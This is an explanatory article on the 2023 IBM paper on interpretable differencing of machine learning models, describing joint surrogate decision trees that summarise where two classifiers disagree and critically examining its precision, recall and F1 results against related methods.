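# Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models: Elizabeth Daly and Colleagues on Describing Where Two Models Disagree

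## Why accuracy does not show what changed between two models

*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (2023) is a paper by Swagatam Haldar, Diptikalyan Saha, Dennis Wei, Rahul Nair and Elizabeth Daly of IBM Research in Bangalore, New York and Dublin. They presented it at the 39th Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The paper sets out a method called IMD, which uses short, readable rules to describe the inputs on which two machine learning models give different answers. IMD fits one simplified decision tree to both models at once.

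The models are classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. A bank might use one that takes "features" such as an applicant's income, age and debts and returns "approve" or "reject". Many classifiers combine hundreds of smaller models or thousands of numerical weights, so nobody can tell the reasons for a decision by reading them. A common remedy is to fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the complex model's outputs, and to read the surrogate instead. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases on which its output matches the complex model's.

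Decision trees make convenient surrogates. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about single features, such as whether income is below 30,000. An input starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each answer, and ends at a leaf, which holds a label. The answers along one path form a rule, which is a list of conditions that must all hold. For example, a rule might lead to "reject" if income is below 30,000 and debts are above 10,000. A difference rule has the same form, but it predicts that two models disagree.

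Haldar and colleagues had four situations in mind. A firm may be choosing among models in a marketplace without access to their internals, and perhaps without knowing what data their makers used. A data scientist may have trained several models on the same data and need to pick one. A team may have retrained a model on newer data and want to know how it behaves before replacing the old version. And many businesses apply hand-written rules to a model's output to reach a decision, so editing the rules can change the decision as much as replacing the model can. People making these choices usually look at accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, or some other overall score.

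### How a more accurate update can do harm

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example, which also appears in a shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). A doctor uses a classifier to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge, so that she can decide who should join a costly support programme. The classifier is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then deploys a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about the change, so she may make wrong decisions about some of these patients.

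The case is hypothetical. The workshop paper describes it as "motivated by real-world applications", and Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a blog post from the same team, introduces it with "Imagine a doctor". Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) mistakenly called it "a real-world example" in *What Changed?*, the direct predecessor of the 2023 paper.

The old version is wrong on 50 of 1,000 patients, and the new version is wrong on 20. If the update corrects 30 old errors and adds none, the two versions disagree on 30 patients. If it corrects all 50 old errors and adds 20 new ones, they disagree on 70. Accuracy rises from 95% to 98% in both cases because the gain depends only on the number of corrected errors minus the number of new ones.

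Bansal and colleagues tested whether such updates hurt people's work in an experiment with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. The workers played a game set on an assembly line, where they had to decide whether box-like objects were defective. An automated assistant named Marvin recommended an answer. A worker who accepted it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. The researchers assigned the true labels at random so that nobody could get better at the task itself, but they made Marvin's errors follow a visible pattern, such as being wrong on all blue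 squares.

The game lasted 150 rounds, and at the 75th the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the error pattern stayed the same. For others it narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors. For the rest, Marvin began making errors on objects it had previously got right. These workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin because they had to relearn when to trust it. Updates that added no new errors raised scores. Performance settled again after the disruption. The game leaves out everything a doctor knows about medicine, so it isolates the effect of relearning but gives little indication of how large that effect would be in a hospital.

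The same team measured how often ordinary retraining produces a classifier that gets wrong what the old one got right. Their compatibility score is the share of the old classifier's correct cases that the new one also gets right. For each of three tasks, predicting reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. More data improved performance on every task, yet compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new classifier is wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right. Few real updates replace a classifier trained on only 200 examples, so routine retraining probably introduces fewer of these errors.

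Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for new errors to the training objective, and found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss in performance. Only those who train the model can use this method, and it reduces new errors without listing them. For updates that remain partly incompatible, they suggested techniques to help users understand how the model has changed.

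Commercial updates show the same mixture of gains and losses. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, compared earlier and later versions of six services, three for tagging images and three for answering questions. They found 63 coherent groups of inputs on which an update significantly worsened performance. Google Cloud Vision improved slightly overall between 2020 and 2022, but its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white images fell by 17.7 percentage points. An update to OpenAI's GPT-3 raised its average score by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, with better answers on 21.2% of questions and worse answers on 14%.

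Newer language models also get some cases wrong that their predecessors got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied these "negative flips" in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, named the howler monkey. In each of five model updates, the old version had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems that the study kept from a programming benchmark, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of these. Sheng and Lu looked for a measurable signal, such as low confidence, that would identify negative flips, and found none that worked best across all tasks and updates.

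Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls it "update opacity" when users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. He describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two matching patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer version's diagnosis is not necessarily the correct one.

### The formal problem

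Haldar and colleagues turned the question of where two models differ into a prediction task. Take two classifiers, M1 and M2, that accept the same inputs and choose from the same labels. For an input x, define a dissimilarity

D(M1(x), M2(x)) = 1 if M1(x) ≠ M2(x), and 0 otherwise.

Anyone with both models can compute this dissimilarity for a given x by running them, but doing so does not describe the inputs for which the value is 1. The task is therefore to learn a human-readable function, D̂(x), that predicts the dissimilarity on new inputs. In the doctor's case, a useful D̂ might be a single difference rule with one condition, "age 75 or over".

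Learning D̂ requires the two models and a sample of inputs from the population of interest. The inputs do not need correct answers attached, because running both models on an input shows whether to label it "same" or "different". A bank can therefore compare two loan models without waiting years to learn which loans fail. Because D̂ is learned without correct answers, it shows where the models disagree but not which one is right.

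Precision and recall measure how well D̂ does. Precision is the share of the cases D̂ flags that are real disagreements, and recall is the share of real disagreements that it flags. A long enough list of rules could raise both on the sample at hand, so Daly and colleagues also limit the size of the description. For trees, they cap the number of successive questions, at six in most of their experiments.

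Bu, Lu and Veeravalli (2018), in *Model change detection with application to machine learning*, present a statistical test for comparing two models of the same mathematical form. Each model is defined by a list of numbers, its parameters, written θ for the old model and θ′ for the new. The test decides whether the distance ‖θ − θ′‖ exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, while keeping the rate of false alarms below a set limit. The result is only a yes or a no, and does not show which patients or customers the change affects. The test is also unsuited to comparing models such as a decision tree and a neural network, because their parameters do not correspond.

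Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested whether making a language model more efficient had made it less accurate. They looked only at benchmark questions where one version succeeded and the other failed, counting b questions that only the original got right and c that only the more efficient version got right. If the change did no harm, b and c should be about equal, and a binomial test shows how unlikely the actual split would be in that case. They could confirm drops in accuracy as small as 0.3% this way. But the test uses only these two counts, so it gives the same result for two updates with the same b and c, even if one spreads its new errors evenly across patients and the other makes them all on elderly patients.

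### The 2021 method and its faults

Two years before the joint surrogate tree, Nair, Daly and Wei had tried to describe the change itself. Their method in *What Changed?*, developed with Massimiliano Mattetti, Öznur Alkan and Yunfeng Zhang, handles binary classifiers on tabular data. It fits a surrogate to each model. Each surrogate is a set of rules that returns the positive label if at least one rule holds and the negative label otherwise. On a mushroom dataset, a single rule was enough: a mushroom is poisonous if it has an odour other than almond or anise. Nair and colleagues report a fidelity of 98.5% for that rule.

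The rules come from an existing algorithm that searches for the rule set with the smallest loss under a cap on the total number of conditions. The loss goes up by one for each positive case that no rule covers, and by one each time a rule covers a negative case. There are too many possible rules to try them all, so the algorithm starts with a small pool and adds a new candidate only if it can lower the loss.

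Fitting the two rule sets independently would cause trouble. When features are strongly correlated, quite different conditions can pick out nearly the same people, and a small change in the training data may tip the algorithm from one wording to another. A reader would then see two unlike rule sets for two models that hardly differ. Nair and colleagues dealt with this by "grounding": when fitting the second rule set, they charge a penalty for every rule of the first set that the second one drops. Let U be the first set of rules and n the number of cases, and let wₖ be 1 if the second set keeps rule k and 0 if it does not. The extra term in the loss is

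cᵤ · n · Σ (1 − wₖ), summed over the rules k in U.

The number cᵤ sets the penalty for dropping an old rule. With 1,000 cases and cᵤ = 0.01, the penalty is ten units of loss, so the method drops a rule only if doing so reduces the rest of the loss by more than ten units.

The last step pairs rules from the two sets one to one so that the total similarity of the pairs is as large as possible. If one set is longer, its extra rules stay unmatched. Similarity can be statistical, which is the number of cases that satisfy both rules divided by the number that satisfy at least one. It can also be semantic, which compares the rules' wording. Two conditions on the same feature then score 0.25 if they compare in different directions, 0.5 if only the values differ, and 1 if they are identical. For example, "over 26 with a master's degree" and "under 26 with a master's degree" have a statistical similarity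 of 0, because nobody satisfies both, but a semantic similarity of 0.625. The method uses the pairs to compute one score between 0 and 1 for the two rule sets, and unmatched rules lower that score.

Nair and colleagues tested whether the method could find changes they had planted in the training data. They used seven datasets, ranging from 569 to 1.3 million cases, and three types of model: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. After fitting a first rule set, they picked one of its rules, took the training cases that satisfied only that rule, and changed each case's label with a probability between 0.5 and 1. They then retrained the model, fitted a second rule set, and counted a success if the comparison listed the chosen rule as changed. The success rate rose as they changed more labels, and came close to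 100% when the grounding penalty was small. Grounding kept the two rule sets more alike, as intended, but at the largest penalty, cᵤ = 0.1, old rules stayed in the second set even though the data no longer supported them.

The test favoured the method because each planted change had exactly the shape of a rule it had already found. A real update may alter a model's behaviour in ways that match no existing rule. The success count also did not penalise false alarms, so a comparison that reported every rule as changed would have scored perfectly. Daly and colleagues warned that planted changes may not capture how models change in real applications.

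They also compared two models without planting any differences. Both models predicted from census-style data whether a person earns more than $50,000. A random forest reached an accuracy of 0.80 and an XGBoost model 0.84, but the statistical similarity of their rule sets was only 0.44. Two of the XGBoost model's rules matched rules in the forest's set and described a group of people whom the models treat alike. Four other XGBoost rules had no match in the forest's set.

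Some of the 0.44 dissimilarity may come from the rule sets rather than the models, and it is hard to know how much. The rule sets had fidelities of 0.94 for XGBoost and 0.81 for the forest, so the forest's rules differ from its output for about one person in five. The models' accuracies do not resolve this, because with two labels, models that are right 80% and 84% of the time could disagree on as few as 4% of people or as many as 36%.

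Haldar and colleagues found two faults in the method when they developed a replacement. One is the forced matching of rules, "a strict condition that may not hold in practice". Suppose the old rule set has one rule for everybody over 60, and the new set has two, one for people over 60 with a pension and one for those without. The decisions are identical, but the old rule can pair with only one of the new ones, so the other shows up as a change.

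The other, more serious fault is that Nair and colleagues never measured how well their rules predict whether the two models agree on a given case. They only checked each rule set against its own model, and the rule sets' errors can outnumber the disagreements they are supposed to identify. In the income example, the two rule sets were wrong about their models on 19% and 6% of cases, while the models may have disagreed on as few as 4%.

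## Building a joint surrogate tree and reading its rules

The simplest way to predict disagreements is to fit one ordinary decision tree to the "same" and "different" labels. Every path that ends in "different" is then a difference rule. Haldar and colleagues call this the direct approach and compare IMD with it.

### Two simpler constructions

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) introduces a direct method called DeltaXplainer. It pools the training data of the two models, labels each case by whether the models agree, fits a decision tree to the labels, and keeps the paths that end in disagreement. If a path has several conditions on one feature, DeltaXplainer merges them into a single range. Users control the length of the description with one setting, the minimum number of cases per leaf.

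In one test, Rida and colleagues trained a random forest on simulated loan applications. They then shifted the ages, salaries and education levels in a later batch and trained a second forest on both batches. DeltaXplainer described the differences between the forests in four rules, all for salaries above 170,824.88. One rule also requires an education level of at most 6.17 and an age above 109.62, and it covers 182 of the 10,000 cases. The age is implausible because the shift pushed many values far outside their usual range.

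DeltaXplainer worked well when a change was abrupt and affected similar cases together. On electricity-price data, with at least 1% of the cases in each leaf, it reached a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.82 after such a change, with an average of seven or eight rules. When the researchers added only slight random noise to the data, precision was 0.52 and recall 0.25. The tree was still correct in about 95% of cases, because the two forests rarely disagreed. When the researchers shuffled feature values, which scatters the disagreements, DeltaXplainer produced about 30 rules and reached a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.51.

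In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) used a language model instead of a tree. They gave it a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and asked it to describe the differences in prose.

Direct trees generally do poorly when disagreements are rare. If two models differ on 6% of inputs, a single leaf labeled "same" is right 94% of the time, so a shallow tree may have no "different" leaf. Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) report in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models (Supplementary Material)* that shallow direct trees had precision and recall near zero on several datasets, while surrogate-based methods found some of the disagreements. When the models disagreed on more than half of the inputs, the direct tree usually did better than the surrogates.

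Haldar and colleagues object mainly that a direct tree omits how the two models reach their decisions. They illustrate this with two classifiers that separate edible from poisonous mushrooms. Both are decision trees, so their logic is easy to inspect, and both rely most on whether a mushroom is odourless. The direct tree does not use odour and splits instead on the stalk root, the cap surface and whether the mushrooms grow in clusters. This makes sense, because a feature that both models use in the same way cannot explain why they disagree. But someone who knows that the classifiers work mainly by smell will find it hard to relate these rules to them. In the joint surrogate tree, odour is again the most important feature. This is almost inevitable for a tree that imitates both models, and it does not show that people understand the rules better.

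The second simple construction fits a separate surrogate tree to each model and predicts a disagreement wherever the two trees give different labels. Its rules come from pairing every leaf of the first tree with every leaf of the second. If the labels in a pair differ and some input could reach both leaves, the conditions on the two paths together form a difference rule.

This can produce a great many rules. A tree that asks six successive questions can have 64 leaves, so two such trees can have up to 4,096 pairs of leaves. The trees also choose their thresholds independently. If one tree splits applicants at an income of 30,000 and the other at 31,000, people between those incomes go down different branches, and the leaves below no longer correspond. Nair and colleagues had used grounding against the same problem in their rule sets.

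### Growing one tree for two models

A joint surrogate tree begins as a single tree. Both models share its questions until a divergence point, where the tree separates into one subtree for each model.

Algorithms for growing decision trees usually try every feature and threshold, and keep the split that leaves the labels least mixed. Entropy is one measure of how mixed they are. If a share p of the cases in a group have one of two labels, the group's entropy is

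E(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 if all the cases have the same label and 1 if half have each. The impurity of a split is the average entropy of its two sides, weighted by the number of cases on each side. Write H₁(s) for the impurity of a split s when the labels are M1's outputs, and H₂(s) when they are M2's. The best shared split is the one with the lowest sum, which is

J = min over s of [H₁(s) + H₂(s)].

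Haldar and colleagues build the tree and extract the rules as follows:

1. Run both models on every input in the sample, so that each input has two labels.
2. Starting at the root, find the best split for M1 and the best split for M2.
3. If both of these have an impurity above zero, use the best shared split instead, and repeat the procedure in each of the two branches.
4. If either has an impurity of zero, create a divergence point. Below it, grow an ordinary decision tree for each model, without any further sharing.
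5. Stop when all the cases in a leaf have the same label or the path reaches the depth limit, usually six questions. Each leaf takes the label that its model gives most often there.
6. At each divergence point, pair M1's leaves with M2's. For every pair with different labels that some input could reach, write a difference rule from the shared conditions above the divergence point and the conditions on the two separate paths.

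The tree also diverges if one model already gives every case at a node the same label, since that model needs no more questions.

Pairing leaves only within a divergence point limits the number of rules. If the models diverge after four shared questions, each has two questions left, so at most four leaves. That divergence point can contribute at most 4 × 4 = 16 rules.

Step 4 is a simplified version of a more general condition. Let I₁ be the lowest impurity that any split achieves for M1, and I₂ the lowest for M2. In the general version, the tree diverges when

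I₁ + I₂ ≤ αJ,

where α is a number that the user chooses, no greater than 1. A smaller α makes sharing more likely. At α = 0.9, for example, the tree diverges only if separate splits reduce the total impurity by at least 10% compared with the best shared split.

Setting α = 1 gives separate surrogates. The best shared split, s*, has an impurity for M1, H₁(s*), that cannot be lower than I₁, the lowest that any split achieves for M1. Likewise, H₂(s*) cannot be lower than I₂. Adding the two inequalities gives I₁ + I₂ ≤ H₁(s*) + H₂(s*) = J, so the condition always holds and the models diverge at the root. If α is negative, the tree practically never diverges, because impurities cannot be negative.

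Haldar and colleagues used the simplified condition in their main experiments so that the models would share as many splits as possible. The condition also saves computation, since the algorithm only has to search for a shared split at nodes where the models do not diverge. The choice of α matters mostly near 1, and results changed little below about 0.5.

Heavy sharing can hide disagreements. Suppose ten applicants reach the end of a shared path at the depth limit, and M1 approves nine while M2 approves six. The majority label is "approve" for both models, so the tree produces no rule here, even though the models disagree on at least three of the ten.

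### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, sixteen loan applicants have incomes from 1 to 8, in tens of thousands, with one homeowner and one non-homeowner at each income. M1 approves homeowners with an income of at least 5 and rejects everyone else. M2 approves the same people, and also non-homeowners with an income of at least 7.

At the root, the split "income below 5" puts eight of the 16 applicants on each side. Both models reject everyone on the lower side, so the entropy there is 0. On the upper side, M1 approves four of the eight, which gives an entropy of 1, and M2 approves six, which gives 0.811. Each side has a weight of one half, so the impurity of the split is 0.5 for M1 and 0.406 for M2. No other split has a lower impurity for either model, although home ownership ties with it for M1.

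Neither impurity is zero, so the two models share a split. Splitting on "income below 5" gives a total impurity of 0.5 + 0.406 = 0.906. Splitting on home ownership gives 1.406, because it leaves M2's labels much more mixed. The joint tree therefore starts with income.

This also shows how α works. The best separate splits have a total impurity of 0.906, the same as the best shared split. At α = 1 the condition is 0.906 ≤ 0.906, which is true, so the surrogates diverge at the first question even though the same question suits both models. M1's surrogate might then start with home ownership and M2's with income, making the two trees look less alike than the models are. At α = 0.9 the condition is 0.906 ≤ 0.815, which is false, so the surrogates share the first question.

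In the lower-income branch both models reject everybody, so there is nothing left to ask. In the upper-income branch, home ownership splits M1's labels perfectly, and the models diverge. M1's subtree needs only that question. M2's subtree needs two, home ownership and "income below 7". Of the pairs of leaves with different labels, only one can contain anybody: non-homeowners whom M1 rejects, and non-homeowners with an income of at least 7 whom M2 approves. The conditions "income at least 5" and "income at least 7" reduce to the stricter one, which gives a single difference rule:

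non-homeowner with an income of at least 7.

The rule covers two people. If one would repay a loan and the other would not, each model is right about one of them, so the two models are equally accurate.

A direct tree would find the same rule by splitting first on income and then on ownership, but its other leaves would only have the label "same". The joint tree also shows that both models reject everyone with an income below 5 and approve every homeowner above that, and that M2 is more lenient where they differ.

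### Two trees from medical data

Haldar and colleagues show a small joint tree for a dataset of 569 breast masses, with at most three questions on any path. M1 is a logistic regression and M2 a random forest. The features are measurements of cell nuclei in microscope images. The tree identifies them only by number, so the names here come from the numbering in *Toy datasets*, a documentation page for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn. The first question is whether the "worst perimeter" is below 116.05, where "worst" means the average of the three largest values in the image.

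For masses at or above 116.05, the forest's surrogate always gives label 0, so the models diverge immediately. The regression's surrogate has two more questions. It gives label 1 if the worst perimeter is below 118.85 and the worst fractal dimension, which measures how irregular the outlines of the nuclei are, is below 0.1. The resulting difference rule is

116.05 ≤ worst perimeter < 118.85, and worst fractal dimension < 0.1.

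In scikit-learn's *load_breast_cancer*, label 0 means malignant and label 1 means benign. Haldar and colleagues probably use the same coding, because 37.26% of their cases have the first label and the same share of scikit-learn's cases (212 of 569) are malignant. If so, the rule predicts that the forest will call these masses malignant and the regression will call them benign.

The rule covers a narrow band of worst perimeters, less than three units wide, while values in the dataset range from 50.41 to 251.2. It describes masses whose nuclei are just large enough to pass the first threshold and have fairly smooth outlines. A hospital choosing between the two models could check the final diagnoses of its past patients in this band.

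The joint tree for a diabetes dataset shows how shared questions make two models easier to compare. The data cover 768 women of Pima heritage, all at least 21 years old, and the models are again a logistic regression and a random forest. Both surrogates split first on glucose. The *Pima Indians Diabetes data set* page from SCI2S, a research group at the University of Granada, defines this as the concentration in blood plasma two hours into a glucose tolerance test.

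When Haldar and colleagues fitted the surrogates separately, the regression's tree split at a glucose level of 133.5 and the forest's at 129.5. A woman with a level of 131 is therefore in the lower branch of the regression's tree and the upper branch of the forest's. In the lower branch, the next split is on a body mass index of 38.35 in the regression's tree and on an age of 28.5 in the forest's. Someone comparing the models has to follow a patient through both trees and cannot easily tell which differences between the trees affect her result.

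The joint tree first splits both models on glucose at 127.5. Women below that level are then split by age at 30.5, and women above it are split by glucose again at 157.5. The tree has seven divergence points, which produce nine difference rules. A reader can follow the shared splits to a divergence point and read the one or two rules that typically sit below it.

The shared threshold is lower than both of the separate ones, which can happen because the algorithm minimizes total impurity and does not average the thresholds. Aligning the trees can mean that the shared question suits each model slightly less well than its own best question would. A short list of rules is not enough to show that the method works, since a tree may have few rules because it misses many disagreements.

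### Refining the rules

Some difference rules are wrong because they come from an impure leaf, which gives one label to cases that the model itself gives different labels. Haldar and colleagues therefore added an optional refinement step. For every leaf that contributes to a difference rule, it checks whether the leaf's own model gives all the cases there the same label. If not, it splits the leaf with one more question. It then recomputes the difference rules from the new leaves, and can repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds or until it reaches some other limit.

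Each round adds one question to some paths and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. Raising the depth limit would instead split impure leaves everywhere, including where the surrogates agree, and so make the whole tree harder to read.

The loan example shows the effect if the depth limit is two questions instead of six. After the shared question about income, M2's subtree has room for only one more, say about home ownership. The leaf for non-homeowners then holds four people, of whom M2 approves two and rejects two. If the tie goes to "approve", the difference rule becomes "non-homeowner with an income of at least 5". The models disagree on only two of the four people it flags, so its precision is 0.5. Refinement splits this leaf at an income of 7, which restores the original rule and raises precision to 1.

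If the tie goes to "reject", M2's surrogate gives the same labels as M1's for all sixteen applicants. The tree then has no difference rule and misses both real disagreements. The leaf is just as impure as before, but refinement skips it because the leaf does not contribute to a rule. In the experiments on real datasets, refinement improved precision on average but lowered recall.

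## How much of the disagreement the rules capture

Haldar and colleagues tested IMD on 13 public datasets with between 569 and 41,034 rows. Nine have two labels and four have between three and seven. On each dataset they trained eleven classifiers of seven types, including logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and naive Bayes. They picked the pair with the largest gap in accuracy and the pair with the smallest, for a total of 26 pairs across the datasets. For each pair they built a joint tree on 70% of the data, with at most six questions on any path, and scored its difference rules on the other 30%. They averaged the results over five random splits.

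Some of the pairs have similar accuracy but often disagree. On a dataset of red wine ratings, a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the labels of the most similar known cases, is 51.88% accurate and naive Bayes is 52.08% accurate, but they disagree on 52% of the wines.

### Fewer rules and more missed disagreements

Separate surrogates are the closest comparison to IMD because the only difference is that they share no questions. They needed 337 rules on average, compared with 21 for IMD. The largest difference was on a dataset of eye movements, where one pair of models took 1,054 rules with separate surrogates and 36 with IMD.

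IMD's precision was 1.55% lower on average than that of separate surrogates, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.269 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods across paired results). Its recall was 23.45% lower (p = 0.0002). Averaged over all 26 pairs, separate surrogates found about 52% of the disagreements and IMD about 44%.

In the abstract, Haldar and colleagues nevertheless claim "no loss in fidelity over naive approaches". This is nearly true of fidelity in the usual sense, which is how often each surrogate matches its own model. According to the figures in the supplement, sharing questions lowers it by only about 0.6 percentage points on average. But fidelity covers all cases, unlike recall, which covers only those on which the models disagree.

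Suppose two models with two labels disagree on 10 of 100 cases, and each surrogate is wrong about its model on five, so each has 95% fidelity. Recall then depends on where the errors fall. If one error falls on each of the ten disagreements, the surrogates agree everywhere and recall is 0. If both surrogates are wrong on the same five cases, and the models agree on those, the surrogates disagree on the same ten cases as the models and recall is 1.

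Something like this happened on "waveform", a synthetic dataset with three labels. For the pair with the smallest accuracy gap, both surrogates had slightly higher fidelity in the joint tree than when fitted separately, but recall fell from 0.32 to 0.02. Shared questions make the two surrogates more alike, which may be why their errors tend to hide disagreements.

### When surrogate errors outnumber disagreements

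A short derivation shows when the method is likely to fail. Write M̂1 and M̂2 for the two surrogates. If both give the same label as their models for an input x, then M̂1(x) ≠ M̂2(x) exactly when M1(x) ≠ M2(x), so the prediction D̂(x) is right. A wrong prediction therefore requires at least one surrogate to err. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the shares of inputs on which the surrogates err, which are 1 minus their fidelities. Then

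P(D̂ ≠ D) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

Every missed disagreement is a wrong prediction. If the models disagree on a share d of inputs, it follows that

recall ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂)/d.

The guarantee is strong when the surrogates make few errors compared with the number of disagreements, and it disappears when there are as many errors as disagreements. The table gives both numbers for six of the pairs.

| Dataset and accuracy gap | Models disagree on | ε₁ + ε₂ | IMD precision | IMD recall |
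|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income), largest | 20% | 3.1% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Tic-tac-toe, largest | 34% | 15.6% | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Bank marketing, largest | 26% | 19.6% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Adult, smallest | 8% | 9.9% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Heloc (home-equity credit), smallest | 17% | 27.6% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Waveform, smallest | 11% | 36.8% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The main paper gives the disagreement rate for 16 pairs of models. IMD's recall averages 0.73 for the five pairs where the surrogates' combined error rate is below the disagreement rate, and 0.25 for the other eleven. Anyone using IMD can compute the error and disagreement rates on their own data, so they can tell in advance whether to trust a short list of rules.

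For the largest-gap pair on "adult", the bound guarantees a recall of about 0.84, and the measured value is 0.88. This pair is also unusually easy. One model uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees. The other is a neural network whose accuracy of 74.53% almost matches the share of people with the more common label (74.68%), so it probably gives nearly everyone that label. The difference rules then only have to describe the people to whom the gradient boosting model gives the rarer label.

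On "heloc", the smallest-gap pair is a gradient boosting model and a random forest. The rules flag about 4% of applicants, but the two models agree on three-quarters of those. Counting the disagreements the rules miss as well, D̂ is wrong for about 19% of applicants, while predicting "same" for everyone would be wrong for 17%.

Recall averages about 0.55 over the 13 largest-gap pairs and 0.32 over the 13 smallest-gap pairs. The second figure is more relevant to routine updates, since a new version usually has about the same accuracy as the old one. That figure may be too high, because the "smallest-gap" pair on the mushroom dataset differs by 3.3 percentage points, although several other models there are 100% accurate and so have no gap between them. Without that pair, the average is 0.29.

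### Comparison with a direct tree and the 2021 method

Haldar and colleagues report that IMD improves F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by an average of 89.76% over a direct tree on the nine datasets with two labels. A few near-zero scores dominate this figure because it averages percentage gains. For one pair of "heloc" models, F1 rises from 0.03 to 0.19, a gain of over 500%. Both "heloc" pairs and one diabetes pair account for about four-fifths of the total. Averaging the F1 scores themselves over the 18 pairs gives about 0.49 for IMD and 0.43 for the direct tree, a gain of roughly 12%.

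Even this advantage is uncertain, because the test for a difference between the two methods gave p = 0.043, which is not significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons. On the four datasets with more than two labels, which the 89.76% figure excludes, the direct tree had the higher F1 on five of eight pairs and IMD on two. The direct tree also used fewer rules on the two-label datasets, about 10 compared with IMD's 16.

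A larger comparison in the supplement, using ten pairs of models from each two-label dataset, supports IMD more clearly. IMD has a higher F1 than the direct tree on 62 of the 90 pairs, and the direct tree's F1 is lower by an average of 14.38% of IMD's score. IMD has a higher F1 than separate surrogates on only 15 pairs. The differences are statistically significant, but Haldar and colleagues caution that many pairs share a model and so are not independent.

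They also trained a gradient boosting model to predict disagreements directly. It is not interpretable, but its scores help explain why IMD misses so many disagreements. On the smallest-gap pair for "adult", it reached an F1 of 0.61 against IMD's 0.23, so the disagreements follow a pattern that the joint tree fails to capture. On "heloc" it scored only 0.14 and 0.05, so the disagreements in that dataset may have no pattern that any short description could capture.

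The paper's other headline figure is a 98.52% improvement in F1 over the 2021 method. That method was a weak baseline because Nair and colleagues designed it to compare rule sets, not to predict disagreements case by case. On ten of the 18 pairs, its recall is 1.00, and its precision is within a percentage point of the disagreement rate wherever the paper gives that rate. Flagging every case as a disagreement would produce these results. The method did well on a few pairs, and on one tic-tac-toe pair it slightly beat IMD, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.82.

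Flagging everyone can nevertheless earn a respectable F1. If the models disagree on a share d of cases, precision is d and recall is 1, so

F1 = 2d/(1 + d).

For the largest-gap pair on "heloc", the models disagree on 23% of cases, so flagging every case would give an F1 of 0.37, about twice IMD's 0.19. Flagging every case would score higher than IMD on seven of the 16 pairs with a published disagreement rate. This is partly a weakness of F1 as a measure, because a description that covers every case is useless to a reader. Precision is more informative, and by that measure IMD's rules usually find groups with more disagreement than average. For the smallest-gap pair on "waveform", however, the models disagree on 10% of the cases the rules flag, compared with 11% of all cases.

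### Adjusting precision and recall

One round of refinement splits the impure leaves behind the difference rules. This raised precision by 11.27% on average and lowered recall by 15.37%, while the average number of rules grew from 21 to 29. Allowing seven questions everywhere produced 41 rules, with lower precision than refinement but higher recall.

The effect of refinement varied by dataset. For one mushroom pair, it raised precision from 0.74 to 0.94 and left recall at 0.71. For the smallest-gap pair on "adult", it raised precision from 0.46 to 0.59, but recall fell from 0.16 to 0.12. Daly and colleagues recommend refinement only where high precision matters most. Someone looking for harmful changes in an update may care more about recall, in which case a deeper tree would be better. At ten questions, IMD's F1 was very close to that of separate surrogates on most pairs, with far fewer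 rules.

Users can also raise α towards 1, the setting that gives separate surrogates. This usually increases both F1 and the number of rules sharply, but the extra rules are not always worth having. On the largest-gap pair of "adult", going from IMD to separate surrogates increases the number of rules from 18 to 70 and leaves precision and recall unchanged. On the smallest-gap pair of "waveform", the same change raises recall from 0.02 to 0.32 but increases the number of rules from nine to 725.

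### Planted changes

In the supplement, Haldar and colleagues also repeated the 2021 test with IMD. They planted a change in the training labels, retrained the model, and ran IMD on the two versions. They planted random rules instead of rules the method had already found, which removed an advantage the method had in the earlier test. The experiment covered eight datasets, four types of model, and five random rules for each probability of changing a label.

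A trial counted as a success if at least one difference rule had a similarity of 0.3 or more to the planted rule. Daly and colleagues call this criterion strict because a single rule has to match, even if several rules together cover the planted change. The success rate rose with the probability of changing a label, and IMD did better than separate surrogates.

In other respects 0.3 is a low threshold. If a planted rule covers 100 people, a difference rule that covers 30 of them and nobody else passes on statistical similarity. Semantic similarity, which compares the rules' wording, is even more lenient and would count "age over 20" as recovering "age over 60". As in 2021, the test doesn't penalise false alarms. It also favours broad rules over narrow ones, which helps IMD because separate surrogates tend to divide the affected region into many small pieces.

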